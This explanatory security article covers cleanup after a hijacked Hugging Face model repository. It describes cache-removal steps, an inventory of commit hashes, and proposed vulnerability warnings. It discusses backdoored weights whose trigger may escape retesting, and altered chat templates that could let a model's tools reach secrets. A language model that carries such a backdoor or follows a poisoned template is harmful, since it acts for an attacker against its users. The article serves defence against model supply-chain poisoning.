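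A safer rule would be to accept a revision only after it has been the newest one on `main` for seven consecutive days. Revision B would never qualify, because C replaced it after six hours. The system should start counting when it first detects the revision, since Git lets committers choose a commit's date. Revisions of a model that changes every few days would never qualify either, so the team would have to approve them by hand.

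### Cleaning up after the announcement

The first team now has to find and remove B. It should save the logs and a copy of an affected disk before deleting anything, in case investigators need them. It can then work through these steps:

1. Pin every service to A, and shut down the copies that still have B in memory.
2. Search for B on every machine that might have loaded it. The command `hf cache ls --revisions`, described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, lists the commits in a machine's cache. The team also has to check container images, mirrors and any folders where developers saved the model outside the cache.
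3. Delete B by its hash. Hugging Face's cache tool removes the revision's folder, any files that no other revision uses, and any branch reference that leads to it. An offline machine can then no longer load B by asking for `main`.
4. Rebuild the affected machines, and replace every secret that B's code could have read.
5. Replace or retest models derived from B, and check the results that B produced.

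Two other cache commands could mislead the team. `hf cache prune` deletes revisions that no branch or tag refers to. On a machine that has been offline since the attack, `main` still refers to B, so the command would keep B and delete A. `hf cache verify` can detect damaged files by checking their checksums, but an intact copy of B would normally pass.

The team has to revoke the old secrets and should create new ones on a machine that never loaded B, because malware on an affected machine could steal the new secrets too.

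How much of this work is necessary depends on what the attacker changed:

| What changed | Machines and secrets | Derived models | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code or a pickle file | Rebuild the machines and replace the secrets | Rebuild any made on an affected machine | Check anything the machine produced |
| Chat template | Replace secrets if the model could use tools that reach them | Replace the template, then retest | Check the answers |
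| Weights in a safetensors file | Replace secrets if the model could use tools that reach them | Retire them and start again from A | Produce them again |

Retesting isn't enough when the weights have changed, because the tests may not include the input that triggers a backdoor. The colleague's fine-tuned model should therefore be discarded, even if it passes every test. Retraining it from A takes time and money, but it removes the doubt about whether the model inherited a backdoor.

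Restoring the model doesn't correct results that were already stored, which are easy to overlook. Many popular models, including those from `sentence-transformers`, turn text into lists of numbers that search systems keep for later use. If B's altered weights produced some of these lists, the team has to compute them again from the original text.

### Why does an inventory of commit hashes matter?

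In the example, two of the four copies that loaded B have disappeared along with their caches, so searching the remaining machines won't reveal them. If each copy had logged its commit hash centrally at startup, the team could find all four in minutes. Without those logs, the team has to assume that every copy that could have started during the attack loaded B, and replace secrets that may never have been at risk.

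Delay also gives the thief more time to use stolen credentials. Checking 400 machines by hand at ten minutes each would take one person about 67 hours, and the credentials might work that whole time.

A useful inventory records the model's address, its full commit hash, and when and where each load happened. It should also show whether the program allowed remote code, which secrets the program could read, and which other models the team made from that revision. The team can use these details to decide which clean-up steps it needs.

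Companies can collect much of this automatically. Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference* describes a function, `scan_cache_dir()`, that reports the commit hash of each cached revision. On short-lived machines, the program has to record the hash as it loads the model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, `transformers` converts `main` to an exact commit and passes the hash along during loading, but this doesn't tie every download to that commit. A program can avoid this by downloading the whole repository at one hash and then loading the model from that folder.

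Unit 42 advises companies to search their source code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments. This can show which programs might use a hijacked model, but not which commit they loaded on a given day.

Finding out what is inside a supplier's product is even harder. Some suppliers provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Practitioners at the 2024 meeting complained that most companies provide these lists only on request, don't always update them, and name only the components they use directly, so a model that one of those components loads could easily be missing from the list.

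### Would anyone warn the users?

Tools such as `npm audit` and `pip-audit` warn developers about known problems in their packages, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Warnings from Protect AI's database and Hugging Face's scans don't reach the programs that load the models. After a takeover, users would have to rely on a notice from the publisher or the hub, or on news reports.

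Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable vulnerability records for models, with links to derived models and the applications that use them. They also suggest that Hugging Face's download functions warn users or ask for approval when a program requests a flagged model. Many other libraries call the same few functions, so changing them would cover a large share of users.

After a takeover, a warning should name the malicious commits. If it covered the whole model, it would also alarm people who had safely pinned an earlier commit, and they might update to the malicious one. A warning shown at download time would also miss machines that already have the malicious revision in memory or load it from a cache without contacting the hub. To find those machines, a company would have to compare each new warning with its own inventory.
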